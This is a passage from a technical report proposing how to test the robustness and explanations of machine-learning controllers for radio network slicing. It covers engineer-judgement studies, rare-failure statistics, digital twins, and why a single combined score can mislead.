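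Testers can count such cases only by showing them to people. Suppose engineers approve 25 of the 100 unacceptable actions when they see only the network readings, and 40 when they also see the explanations. The explanations have caused 15 more mistakes. Neither the 90 percent nor the 85 percent pass rate would reveal this increase, which is probably the most important number for an operator that relies on engineers to catch a controller's errors.

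### A proposed test for the slicing controller

No published study appears to have tested a radio controller's robustness and explanations together, with engineers judging the results. The test proposed below combines parts of the separate experiments. Its details, including the numbers, would need to be checked in a pilot study.

The first task is to choose valid perturbations, which should cover ordinary changes and faults as well as attacks.

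| Alteration | How testers produce it | What an acceptable controller does |
|---|---|---|
| New traffic mix | Every emulated user draws 1.5 Mbit/s | Keeps each slice within its service limits |
| Burst | Low-latency users double their traffic for two seconds | Gives that slice at least as many blocks as before |
| Radio fade | The emulator weakens one slice's signal | Adapts without starving the other slices |
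| Lost reports | Software drops one report in ten | Makes nearly the same decisions |
| False reports | Software replaces buffer readings with plausible lower values | Keeps the real queue within its limit |

For the first three alterations, testers change the emulated network and let the base station produce the readings, so the numbers are consistent. When testers edit reports directly, they need rules to keep the numbers consistent. For example, packets are limited to 1,500 bytes, so a slice that sends 4 Mbit/s for 250 ms must report at least 84 packets. Testers should also keep some kinds of alteration out of the robust controller's training, because otherwise a good result may show only that the controller has learned to handle the alterations it was trained on.

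The test would compare a standard neural controller, a robustly trained one with the same architecture, and a readable one, such as a short program or a set of formulas. All three should perform about equally well on unaltered traffic, because robust training made the image classifiers less accurate, and a controller that responds weakly to all its inputs may have very stable explanations for that reason alone.

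Testers can't always match the controllers' performance. DeRAN's formulas earned less reward than their neural teacher, and stopping the teacher's training early to match them might also change its explanations. Testers could report the comparison twice, once at matched performance and once with each controller at its best. They should also give every controller the same safety shield or none, unlike in the DeRAN experiment. Training each neural controller at least five times would show how much its explanations vary by chance.

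Testers would need to measure service violations in a closed loop, where each allocation affects the next queue. But once two controllers choose different allocations, they receive different inputs, which makes their explanations hard to compare. Testers would therefore compare explanations separately, by saving several thousand network states and giving every controller the same original and altered copies.

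When the action stays the same, testers measure how much the explanation changes. They should report this change and the change in the controller's output scores separately, because dividing one by the other made the results on images hard to interpret. The explanations should be in terms of the 90 original readings rather than the nine compressed numbers.

An explanation can correctly name the same cause before and after the controller's action changes. Suppose a burst raises the low-latency buffer and the packet count, and the controller increases the slice's share from 11 blocks to 17. Testers restore each reading in turn to its earlier value, as far as the validity rules allow. If restoring the buffer brings the allocation back to 11 and restoring the packet count leaves it at 17, the explanation should name the buffer. It may also have named the buffer before the burst, when a short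 queue was the reason for the smaller share. A test that rewarded explanations just for being different would mark this correct answer as a failure.

Testers should also test faithfulness in a similar way on every case, including those where the controller's action doesn't change. They replace the highest-ranked readings with values from a similar recorded state and measure the effect on the controller's output, then do the same with randomly chosen readings for comparison. For a readable program, the code is an exact account of the decision, so the open question is whether engineers can use it.

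Testers may also want to know whether an explanation leads an engineer to the altered reading. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured this for attacks on intrusion detectors. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6 percent of cases, and their version with protocol rules did so in 15 percent. An analyst who checked only the top feature would therefore still miss the alteration in 85 percent of cases. This measure differs from faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should give a low score to an altered reading that doesn't affect the model's output.

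In the last part, network engineers have five minutes to diagnose each case. Each engineer sees either the network readings alone, the readings with an attribution, or the readings with the readable controller's rule. The engineer names the likely cause and decides whether to approve or override the action. Testers record the answer, the time taken and the engineer's confidence. Some of the actions must be wrong, and engineers shouldn't know how many.

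This part needs more people than most such studies have used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrongly approved actions from 25 to 40 percent, testers need about 150 independent judgements of wrong actions in each group. Twenty engineers judging eight wrong actions each could supply 160 judgements for one group, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so testers would need more than 150. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also leave the effect of their audit on analysts' decisions to studies with people, and regard the audit itself as a technical screening.

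### How much testing a rare failure needs

A controller may pass every case and still fail too often for a live network. The calculation for Deutsche Telekom's first 100 actions works for any number $n$ of independent trials. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

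After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a controller that decides every 250 ms, or 345,600 times a day, would fail about 346 times a day at one base station.

However, a controller's successive decisions are not independent, because each one affects the readings for the next. A queue that is too long now will probably still be too long 250 ms later. Traffic and radio conditions also persist, and the controller uses the same weights for every decision, so if it misjudges a situation, it is likely to repeat the mistake until the situation changes.

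Three thousand successive decisions take only 12.5 minutes. If conditions change about once a minute, the run covers roughly 12 separate situations. With $n=12$, the formula gives 22 percent, so the system could fail in that share of situations and still complete the run without a failure. Consecutive failures are also worse for customers. If 346 bad allocations are spread over a day, each lasts a quarter of a second and few people will notice, but 346 in a row would disrupt a service for almost a minute and a half.

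A more sensible test counts longer periods, such as ten minutes, and records whether each contains a service violation. A day has 144 such periods, so about 432 periods without a violation, or three days of emulation, would support a claim of at most one bad period a day per cell, if the periods are varied enough to count as independent. An operator with 10,000 cells could still have 10,000 bad periods a day. Showing that the whole network has at most one a day would take about 4.3 million periods without a violation, or 82 years of emulating a single cell in real time.

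Testers can save time by making dangerous conditions more common in tests than in normal operation. Suppose deep radio fades occur in one period out of 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 periods would contain about three. If testers put a fade in half of the 3,000 runs, they get 1,500 examples. If the controller fails in 15 of them, its failure rate during fades is about 1 percent, so fades would cause failures in about one in 100,000 periods of normal operation. This estimate depends on how accurately testers know the frequency of fades and how realistic the emulated fades are. It does not cover conditions that no one thought to include.

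Testers also need to provoke failures when they evaluate explanations of wrong actions, because wrong actions are rare. To estimate the share of wrong actions that engineers would approve to within 10 percentage points, testers need roughly 100 different examples. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, collecting that many would take about 100,000 random trials. Provoking failures is much quicker, but engineers may find provoked failures easier or harder to recognise than natural ones.

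Dependence also weakens some methods that guarantee an error rate. Cresswell describes conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible answers instead of one. After calibration on separate data, the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 95 percent. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that their order makes no difference. The order of a controller's readings does matter, because they depend on its earlier actions. An operator that used such sets to decide when to call an engineer would therefore have to measure the error rate in a closed loop.

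### Toolkits and digital twins

Two open-source libraries cover parts of the proposed test. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates attacks and applies defences, and Quantus scores explanations on properties including faithfulness and stability. A researcher can use both on the same model, but has to add the closed loop, the joint counts and the rules for valid network traffic. The libraries are therefore most useful for the stage that uses saved network states.

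A digital twin, a simulated or emulated copy of a network, can provide the closed loop. The experiments with the slicing controller use Colosseum this way. *ROBUST-6G* (Siniarski, Sandeepa and Liyanage, 2024) describes a European project that planned a simulated environment, based on ETSI's framework, where researchers would measure attacks and defences by their effect on KPIs. The project also planned a console that shows staff why an AI agent made a decision and lets them intervene.

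In the same paper, Siniarski and colleagues stated in 2024 that no unified framework existed for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI, and that the project would develop one. They consider explainability essential to trustworthy AI, but list only security, robustness and fairness as parts of the planned framework. They do plan to use explanations to improve the detection of attacks. That would test whether explanations help a defence, but staff might still be unable to use them.

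A digital twin also reflects the assumptions of the people who built it. If engineers train and test a controller on data from the same twin, an unrealistic model of radio interference will affect both, and the controller will look better than it is. Soundrarajan and colleagues recommend starting in a testbed and moving on to production networks, which have much more data. On a production network, an operator could first let the controller recommend actions without carrying them out. Engineers could then check its explanations on real traffic, but they couldn't observe the effects of the recommended actions because another controller would still be running the network.

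### The case against one combined score

Cresswell argues that researchers should evaluate all the main aspects of trustworthy AI together because of the conflicts he collected between them. His argument implies that testing only robustness and explanations is too narrow for an operator that trains on customers' traffic, since all six defences in one study he cites made privacy worse. A broader test takes more work, because Cresswell's five aspects form ten pairs and each pair may need its own experiment. An operator could reasonably start with the properties whose failure would do the most harm in its network.

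Combining the results into one score can hide important differences between controllers. Suppose controller A takes acceptable actions in 99 percent of cases and gives faithful explanations in 60 percent, while controller B scores 80 percent on both. B has the higher average, 80 to 79.5, although it takes 20 times as many unacceptable actions. Different weights would reverse the order, and no experiment can show which weights are right.

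Designers can also raise a combined score without improving what matters. Under the training bonus for the attention-based controller AE-MAPPO, an explanation that always names the same single reading would receive the maximum score for sparsity and stability, which together make up 60 percent of the bonus, even if the explanation had no connection with the decision.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues report six results separately in their audit: faithfulness, repeatability, stability under attack, agreement between methods, usefulness for choosing features, and computing time. They call the audit "noncompensatory" because a good result on one measure can't make up for a poor one on another. Their findings on agreement support this choice. LIME and SHAP ranked the features of one neural network in almost unrelated orders on one dataset, with a correlation of −0.14. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients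 had correlations above 0.9 on three datasets, but both compared each input with the same kind of reference record. Their agreement may come partly from that shared choice, and an average would count it as independent confirmation.

The practical argument for a single score is that an operator can install only one controller for a given task, so someone has to weigh the results eventually. Readers may find it as hard to see how that person weighed them from separate tables as from a formula. A reasonable compromise is to set minimum requirements before the test and compare only the controllers that meet all of them. For example, the operator might accept at most one bad period per cell a month, require faithful explanations for 80 percent of unacceptable actions, and reject any explanation that makes engineers approve more wrong actions than they would without it. If two controllers qualify,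 the operator can choose the one that gives customers better service or costs less to run. If none does, the operator can keep its existing fixed rules and show the engineers which requirement each controller failed.
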